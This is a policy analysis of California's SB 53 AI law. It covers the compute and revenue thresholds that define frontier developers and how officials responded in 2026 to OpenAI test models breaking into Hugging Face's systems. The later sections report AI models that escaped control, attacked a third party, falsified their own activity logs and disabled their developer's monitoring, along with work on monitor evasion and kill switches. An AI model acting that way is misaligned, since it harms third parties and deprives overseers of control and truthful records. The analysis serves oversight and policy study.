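Anthropic is very likely still a frontier developer, because training even one frontier model qualifies a company. The statement covers "most" of the models the company released in 2026 and does not name them. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with the most capable models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations, while several Opus models probably used less. The statement also leaves out unreleased models, which SB 53 covers if they are large enough. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, and the one from November scores well above the company's best released model.

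Anything Anthropic publishes about a Claude model below the threshold is voluntary, and an accident with that model would not count as a critical safety incident. McCandlish said an incident connected with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had already fallen outside the rules because they relied on the compute threshold alone.

This is strong evidence that the definition of a frontier model no longer does what the statute says it should. Nesov quotes McCandlish as saying that the models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations included ones that "have pushed the frontier of capabilities". A definition of frontier models should include those. But the evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which cannot see its rivals' training records. If other developers are less efficient, the threshold may still cover their best models.

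The disclosure also shows how poorly outsiders can verify compute. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks most of them took fewer than 10^26, which would make his earlier estimate at least three times too high for those models and change whether they legally count as frontier models. The forecast of 30 models may also be too high if it relied on similar public estimates.

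### The $500 million threshold

There is less evidence on the revenue threshold. Its great advantage is that outsiders can often check whether a company meets it, because listed companies publish their revenue. Anthropic became a listed company in November.

Revenue is a poor measure of a young AI company's resources, though. A startup might raise $5 billion from investors and spend most of it on training before selling anything. It would be a frontier developer under SB 53 but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a framework. The threshold also lags, since it is based on revenue from the preceding calendar year. A company whose revenue rose from $400 million in 2026 to $4 billion in 2027 would become a large frontier developer only in January 2028.

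A spending test would cover such companies sooner. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. The department could recommend treating a frontier developer as large if it exceeds either a revenue threshold or a spending threshold. The effect would depend on how many developers with less than $500 million of revenue train models above 10^26 operations, and SB 53 does not collect that number either.

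### Three invented models

Three made-up models show how much the choice of test matters. An AI lab trains a very large model and, a year later, an efficient one that performs just as well. An insurance company downloads an open model, whose weights anyone can use, and fine-tunes it to process claims.

| | The lab's large model | The lab's efficient model | The insurer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
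| Developer's annual revenue | $10 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| Operations this developer used | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 10^22 |
| Total operations, including earlier training by others | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Spending on the model | $400 million | $80 million | $1 million |
| Scores above a set level on tests of dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The next table applies five tests. The spending test is Michigan's, and its results assume that the lab spent more than $100 million in each year and the insurer did not. The developer size test covers every foundation model that a company with more than $500 million in revenue trains or modifies.

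| Test | The lab's large model | The lab's efficient model | The insurer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present text (10^26 operations) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Same text with 10^25 operations | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Capability | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Development spending | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Developer size | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The insurer's model is the hardest to classify under the present text. It is a frontier model, because the count of computing operations includes the original training run. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold, and the insurer used about a ten-thousandth of the threshold amount. The better reading is that the insurer has no duties under SB 53. A lawyer could argue that the operations in the original run count toward the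 insurer's total, since the definition of a frontier model includes them. The department could recommend adding a sentence that limits a developer's count to its own operations, which would remove this doubt.

Leaving the insurer out is usually sensible, because it has added little to what the model can do and the company that trained the original is better placed to assess it. The exception is a modification that removes the model's safeguards, which takes very little compute. A capability test would cover that case, but it would also require every large company that adapts a strong open model to check whether it can help with, say, biological weapons.

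A developer test can be narrower than the one in the table. A proposed ballot measure on the California Attorney General's website would cover companies that meet a test of scale and either have their main frontier AI research site in California or have at least 100 people working on frontier AI there. It would presumably not cover the insurer.

### Scoring the tests

The table below scores each test from 0 to 2 on four of the five matters the department must consider. It omits the fifth, stakeholder input, because that is a step in the process and not a property of a test. The scores are judgments, and someone else could reasonably change several of them by a point.

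| Test | Matches federal or international thresholds | Early certainty | Simplicity | Outside verification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 10^25 operations | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Capability | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Development spending | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Developer size | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Compute does well on early certainty because a company plans a training run before it starts. It loses a point on simplicity because of the questions about earlier versions and distillation. A threshold of 10^25 also has the advantage of matching the EU's.

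Lowering the threshold would also make it easier for outsiders to verify whether the law covers the best models. If an outsider estimates that a model was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and the true figure is 8 × 10^25, they would wrongly conclude that the law covers it under a threshold of 10^26, but they would be right under a threshold of 10^25. Outsiders would then be unsure about models further from the frontier, where a mistake probably matters less.

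A developer cannot be sure how a model will score on capability tests until it has trained the model, and people disagree about which tests to use and how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities. Outsiders can test a released model but not one kept internal. Spending is the worst measure, because a company has to divide salaries, shared chips and failed experiments among its models, and nobody outside can check how it did so.

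Tests that are easy to run score well on the list of matters. Developer size therefore ranks near the top, even though it is a bad definition of a frontier model because it would cover the insurer and every other big company that adapts an open model, but miss a brilliant startup with no revenue. Capability follows the frontier most closely but ranks near the bottom. The department should therefore give the statute's stated aims at least as much weight as the list.

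### Whether to keep compute

The best argument for keeping compute in the definition is that every alternative is harder to apply. Arnold and Bernardo argued in April 2025 that compute correlates strongly with advanced capabilities and is difficult to evade. They pointed out that when models use the same amount of compute to answer a question, the one with more training compute tends to do better. Anthropic's disclosure doesn't contradict this. Among models built with the same methods, the larger one is still usually stronger, and McCandlish himself calls compute an important foundation of AI research. But the relationship between operations and capability changes as methods improve, so a fixed threshold goes out of date even if compute remains the right measure.

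The disclosure weakens the claim that a compute threshold is hard to evade. That claim depended on the assumption that a developer who stayed under the threshold would end up with a noticeably worse model. Anthropic evidently built leading models with fewer than 10^26 operations without much sacrifice. Nothing suggests it was trying to avoid the law, but another company could stay under the threshold for that reason.

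Uniformity is another reason to leave the definition alone. Reason Foundation warns that if five or ten more states write their own definitions, developers will have to deal with a dozen sets of rules. It favors keeping definitions aligned with shared national and international standards. New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording, so if California changed its definition, the three states would at first differ. The difference might not last long, because the other two could adopt the new threshold too.

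Some people object that a lower compute threshold would burden startups. In October, the investor David Sacks criticized a federal bill that set the threshold at 10^25 operations, and he said Anthropic had written it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point about the long run, because compute gets cheaper and each year more companies will be able to afford 10^25 operations. Under SB 53, however, a company below the revenue threshold only has to produce a short transparency report for each new model and report any critical safety incident. California could also lower the compute threshold for large developers only, as Anthropic recommends.

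California could also use compute as a first filter and then assess capability. Arnold and Bernardo favor this approach because compute can be used to determine early and fairly clearly whether a model is covered, while capability is more closely related to risk. The law might presume that any model above 10^25 operations is a frontier model and let a developer rebut this by showing that the model falls well short of the leading ones on agreed tests. They also suggest exempting models that have been in use for months without contributing to a particular risk. State officials would have to judge those claims, and the Department of Technology currently has no such role.

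California could avoid most of that work with a narrower addition. It could extend SB 53 to any model from a large frontier developer that performs at least as well as one of the developer's models already covered by the law. Developers routinely compare their own models, so they would know before release whether a new one qualified, and outsiders could check using public benchmarks. In the example, this would cover the lab's efficient model but not the insurer. It would not reach a company whose models were all below the threshold, so it would work better alongside a lower threshold than in place of one.

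Kaplan and McCandlish would look beyond training runs altogether. Anthropic proposes judging developers partly on what their finished models can do, how well the models can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new systems is done by AI. These would be better guides to risk than any count of operations, but they suit rules on what a company may do more than a definition of who has to file reports, because a company needs to know whether the definition covers it before the model exists.

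On present evidence, the department should recommend a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, with a rule for equally capable models from the same developer. The case would be firmer if the department knew how many models and companies each threshold would add. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count which companies to cover among California's important early choices. The state would currently be basing that choice largely on what one company decided to publish.

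Some of the missing information may be easy to get. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to internal data comparable to what its own risk teams have, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. These evaluators could confirm which compute band each model falls into without publishing the exact figure. The department could also ask the few large developers for the bands. They could refuse, but Anthropic has already published more than half of the answer.

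## California's first year: which information moved policy in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By November, California's governor was proposing state safety standards, outside testing and a power to shut models down in an emergency. The reports that SB 53 requires seem to have had almost no influence on these proposals. Officials learned most of what they knew from the two companies, outside investigators and journalists, and the attorney general got a little more by subpoena.

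### Why the state did not require a report

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models had caused it. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody claimed that the breach had caused any of these. Only the fourth kind, deception, might have applied. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds each of its elements uncertain.

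The first element is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The models had certainly got past OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to finish their task. In July, no public account showed whether they had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation conducted with OpenAI's permission. They found that the models had falsified parts of their own activity logs. This is good evidence of deception, but it appeared more than two weeks after Snow testified.

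The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading is closer to the text. OpenAI's test measured how well its models could hack in a controlled setting and, as far as outsiders know, was not designed to elicit deception or an attack on a real company.

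The hardest element to satisfy is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute's thresholds are more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the breach injured nobody and cost little by comparison. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises catastrophic risk a little, so "materially" must exclude some increases.

The state could still have argued that a report was due. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The Hugging Face incident involved both on a small scale. The small amount of harm should not settle the question, because this element concerns the risk that an incident demonstrates. But a company's lawyer could reasonably have advised that no report was due.

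Arnold and Llerena object to how the category works. A developer has to decide whether its model was deceptive, and how much the risk has grown, before it knows whether it must report, but a report should help answer those questions. "The purpose of incident reporting is to produce that information," they write. For example, officials could not classify the incident without knowing that the logs had been falsified, and they learned this only because OpenAI let investigators in.

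A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the law's scope, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". Excluding ordinary password thefts is sensible, because they reveal little about a company's models. But California could exclude them and still require a report whenever a developer's model breaks into someone else's system.

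Arnold and Llerena would go further and require companies to report unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities in a dangerous field, such as hacking or biology, or that show a failure of safety or security. To limit the burden, a company could send a short notice first and a fuller report after dealing with the emergency. They would also let an agency change which events companies must report, because some kinds of event will stop being informative once people understand them.

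A wider definition would not have alerted the state to the attack any sooner. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI in November, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its models only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. Developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed, so the state also needs reports from victims or some outside check on how well companies monitor their models.

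### From the August hearing to the November report

Officials in other governments had to rely on the press as well. On August 4, a group of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter from the office of the Iowa Attorney General (2026) that linked to articles by Reuters and Tom's Hardware. Mission Local reports that members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records and got little.

At the August 10 hearing, seven months after SB 53 took effect, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She chairs the committee that had reviewed the bill, and if she could not tell, few other legislators could. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had warned that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to depend on media reports,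 whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

#### OpenAI's request

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it supported only after Newsom signed it. OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

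The request gave legislators a useful admission that a model can be dangerous before its release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, was skeptical of OpenAI's motives but noted that this idea is still new to policymakers. They are more likely to believe it when a developer tells them.

The company's proposed wording was narrow, though. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face breach but not a model that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring. In October, the company reported that models it was using internally had done this. A legislature that copied OpenAI's definition would have left out another kind of incident that turned up within two months.

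OpenAI could also gain from stricter rules. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura thinks the extra costs could protect established developers from smaller competitors, but he added that the safeguards might be necessary anyway. OpenAI made much the same argument about costs a year earlier, when it opposed state rules and told Newsom that young companies often cannot absorb them. California could avoid most of the problem by applying the new duties only to large frontier developers.

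#### The executive order

The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and SB 53's definition of an incident was still unchanged when Newsom signed the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18. It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to study at least four changes to the law, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services:

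- placing independent verification organizations inside large developers' labs
- having such organizations verify the developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and checking regularly that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover a range of cases in which a developer loses control of a model

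Newsom justified acting by citing apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI, and AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He also cited calls from within the industry for slower development and stricter rules. The order credits SB 53 with setting baseline requirements, but it does not cite any document that a company filed or published under the law. It mentions the frameworks and transparency reports only as documents that someone should check.

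Public alarm had grown quickly. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes the order as a response to the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and to fears of catastrophic harm. Earlier that month, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and several industry leaders had endorsed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for slower development. Newsom, who had vetoed a kill switch requirement two years earlier, was also considering a special legislative session.

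#### The attorney general's lawsuit

On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint's caption does not mention SB 53, but the law might still become part of the case because an unfair competition claim can rest on a violation of another statute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and broke its own internal policies. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the suit as a case about endangering the public.

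According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state's view of the Hugging Face incident also applied to all of these, SB 53 would have captured none of them. The public does not know how serious most of them were or how OpenAI counted them. A few may have been as serious as the Hugging Face breach, and many may have been trivial. Legislators would need a breakdown by severity to write a good definition.

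Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also objected that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

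That complaint has some merit. Bonta used OpenAI's own publications against it, including its October report about disabled monitoring and a later research paper on how hard advanced models are to supervise. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that when reporting is voluntary, the companies that share the most will face the most scrutiny. A rival that had similar incidents and kept quiet would have given Bonta less evidence. If other developers conclude that silence is safer, the lawsuit could lead them to volunteer less of the kind of information that moved policy in 2026. A broad duty to report would weaken the incentive to stay quiet, because every developer would have to disclose the same things.

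#### The November report

Two days after the suit, the state released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the report Newsom had ordered. The Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the official summary, describes five main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing at every stage of a model's development, widen incident reporting, and gain the authority to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

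Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Where the evidence for each recommendation came from

The table compares each recommendation with earlier proposals and with the reasons officials gave in 2026.

| Recommendation | Earlier proposal | Main reasons given in 2026 | Source of the information |
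|---|---|---|---|
| State safety standards | A ballot measure, by January 2026, for a state commission to regulate frontier AI companies | Dozens of incidents and a lack of federal rules | Companies' announcements and the press |
| Independent testing | SB 1047's audits in 2024; the governor's working group in March 2025 | The same incidents | The same sources, plus expert judgment |
| Wider incident reporting | The July 2025 version of SB 53 | Incidents that SB 53 did not cover | Companies' announcements and the press |
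| Emergency shutdown | SB 1047's kill switch in 2024 | The same incidents | Companies' announcements and the press |
| Limits on AI that builds its successors | None in SB 1047 or SB 53 | Companies' efforts to automate AI research | Expert judgment and companies' statements |

The official summary attributes none of the five recommendations to a report that SB 53 requires. Most of the proposals also predate the incidents. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) was already analyzing the proposed state commission in January, less than three weeks after SB 53 took effect. KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) reports that, more than a year before the Hugging Face breach, the working group asked lawmakers to establish independent evaluation of models. Three of the five recommendations address questions Newsom had put to the agency.

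The incidents therefore explain why California acted in the fall of 2026 better than they explain what it proposed. They had a large effect on political will, leading a governor who had rejected a kill switch and outside audits to ask for both. But knowing that a breach had happened would not much help someone decide how often to test a model or how quickly a company must be able to shut one down.

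Wider incident reporting is the exception. The Hugging Face breach revealed a specific defect in the law, which did not require the developer to tell the state that its model had attacked another company. The July 2025 version of SB 53 suggests a rough fix, because its broader definition would have been more likely to cover the breach.

The case for a cap on recursive self-improvement depends the least on past incidents and the most on expert judgment. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also told California to prepare for recursive self-improvement. They worry that AI could fully automate AI research and possibly cause an intelligence explosion, a runaway increase in what AI can do. To set a sensible cap, officials would need to know how much of each company's research its models already do and how closely people supervise them. Companies could include this information in their internal-use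 summaries under SB 53, but the law does not require it.

#### What investigators could not examine

METR and Redwood Research provided the best independent evidence about the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI limited what they could examine. Their review covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

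Those limits exclude much of the information lawmakers need. Arnold and Llerena list questions that the public could not answer in July, such as how OpenAI detected the breach, whether earlier incidents should have warned it, whether it had secured the test properly, and what it would change before restarting. SB 53's incident form includes none of these questions. The outside investigators promised not to examine several of them, and Bonta says he could not get full answers by subpoena. By November, mandatory reporting, voluntary access and law enforcement had all provided too little information about a company's own failures.

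Voluntary disclosure was also incomplete. Anthropic and Meta announced similar incidents soon after OpenAI did, which suggests that one company's disclosure can encourage others. But in September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

#### Whether confidential reports had a hidden influence

SB 53's confidential filings may have influenced the November report without being cited. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and internal-use summaries, and it advised the agency that wrote the report. The office's staff could have drawn on the filings to influence a recommendation. Outsiders cannot check because the filings are exempt from public records requests.

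There is weak, indirect evidence that the confidential reports did not have a large hidden influence. Newsom signed SB 53 and has repeatedly defended it, so if its reports had helped the state understand the problem, he would have had good reason to say so. When Mission Local asked his office about the law's failure to cover the incident, a spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs" and did not claim that the filings had been useful. The evidence is weak because officials may not want to discuss confidential reports at all.

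OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach. Some officials may therefore have known more than the public did in July, but OpenAI could have communicated with them without SB 53.

### What the published documents added

The frameworks and transparency reports are public, so their influence is easier to look for. They had some effect on public debate in 2026 but much less on proposals for new rules.

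In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high. The Midas Project argued that, under the framework, this rating required safeguards against misaligned behavior that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

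Disclosure partly worked as intended. Outsiders compared two public documents and found that OpenAI may have broken a promise, which under SB 53 could be a violation of law. But the argument then depended on the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written itself, and no independent body was responsible for interpreting it. The most useful lesson for legislators is that frameworks need clearer wording and someone to verify them. Newsom did ask about independent verification in his order, though he did not mention the dispute.

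Published commitments also let researchers see which promises companies have withdrawn. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that regularly assesses nine leading AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers, according to KQED. SB 53 should make such changes easier to notice because large developers now have to justify them publicly. But the companies had begun publishing such commitments voluntarily, so the institute might well have found the same thing without the law.

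The same doubt applies to OpenAI's announcement in August that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for hacking ability. The company paused some internal work on the model until it had better security. The announcement gave lawmakers a warning about a model that nobody outside the company could use yet. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover thresholds of this kind, but OpenAI had used them before the law existed.

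Researchers have done little systematic work on whether the documents published under SB 53 are accurate or complete. Bauer-Kahan's remark at the August hearing suggests that legislators had not done this work either. A small team could compare every large developer's framework, topic by topic, in a few weeks, and the comparison would help the committee that drafts the next bill.

#### What internal-use summaries could contain

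A proposal from April 2026 would make the confidential summaries more informative. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Jacob Charnock and three colleagues suggest disclosures in four areas:

| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research ability; the share of internal computing used by unreleased models |
| Use | Tasks given to the models; how long they run without human direction; the share of changes to training systems that an expert reviews |
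| Safeguards | Monitoring methods; attempts to make a model fool its monitors |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behavior |

Several of these would have been relevant in July. A company that had to report whether its models could fool its monitors would have had to test for it, and officials would have known from a vague answer where to ask more. Knowing the share of computing that goes to internal models would also help with a cap on recursive self-improvement, since a large shift toward internal use can mean that AI is doing more of the research.

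Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that publishing such details could reveal a company's strategy or encourage rivals to race. They propose that companies publish only summaries and give the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted outsiders. Companies would report test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. The 90-day interval fits the usual quarterly schedule under SB 53.

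The proposal has two gaps that matter for California. First, it covers a company's procedures for handling incidents but not the number of incidents, which Bonta eventually obtained from OpenAI. Second, it covers models that do important work inside the company, such as writing code or running experiments, but might not cover a model that is only being tested, as the models that attacked Hugging Face were. It is also unclear whether "internal use" in SB 53 includes testing. The Legislature could fix both problems by requiring each summary to list every loss of control during training, testing or internal work, with a line on its cause.

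Self-reporting of this kind still works best with an outside check, because a company's summary can't include weaknesses that no one has found yet. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

### Two readings of the year

Critics think SB 53 failed in its main purpose. A company covered by the law had the year's most important evidence about loss of control, and the law did not require the company to report it. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed 2024 bill, would have covered the incident. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have put state policy about two years ahead. Both claims are hard to test, and Wiener is defending his own bill. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret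 opposing it. Khanna wants federal regulation instead.

On a more favorable reading, SB 53 exposed its own weakness and gave officials something to revise. Because it defines a critical safety incident, legislators could call the emergency office to a hearing and ask why a widely reported hack did not qualify. OpenAI could frame its request as an amendment, and Newsom could order a study of one definition. That study took two months, while the working group's final report came almost nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

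Part of this second reading is weak. SB 53's built-in review covers only which models and developers the law applies to, and the Department of Technology stopped taking comments on it before the breach. The revision came instead from an executive order, which Newsom could have issued without such a law. The faster pace in 2026 may also reflect public alarm, or the earlier working group's report, which gave drafters a starting point.

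A better argument for SB 53 is that it left a visible gap in incident reporting. Legislators can act more easily on the public failure of a specific clause than on a general worry, and the proposal to widen incident reporting follows directly from that failure. But this would be an odd defense of a disclosure law, because it implies that SB 53 helped mainly through an omission, which people noticed only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to speak.

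Other legislatures offer little evidence that reports have to come before legislation. Illinois required audits without waiting for California's first annual reports. Members of Congress who sponsored federal bills in late 2026, including Representative Lori Trahan with her FRONTIER Act, had no annual reports from California to cite. They could have used published frameworks, or incident reports if the state had shared any in confidence, but newspapers had already covered the incidents.

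So far the critics have the better of the argument, although several pieces of evidence could change that:

- **OpenAI's internal-use summaries from spring 2026.** The company noticed irregular activity in May. If a summary mentioned it and the emergency office did nothing, the law produced the right information and officials failed to use it. If the summary left it out, the law asked for too little. If the office passed on a warning that shaped the November report, SB 53 contributed more than anyone outside can see.
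- **The bill that legislators introduce in 2027.** Committee analyses might cite a framework, a transparency report or a filing as the reason for a particular provision. Changes between drafts would be more convincing than a mention in the introduction.
- **Action in states without a disclosure law.** They know about the Hugging Face breach too. If they adopt similar rules just as quickly, SB 53's visible gap probably made little difference. California would need some allowance in this comparison, because it is home to most of the companies and has more reason to act.

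Outsiders cannot see the summaries, but a legislative committee could ask the emergency office whether it received any warning before July. The office could probably answer yes or no without revealing a secret. Its first annual report on critical safety incidents will not include that information. If the office keeps to the view Snow gave in August, the report will also omit the best-known AI safety incident of 2026.
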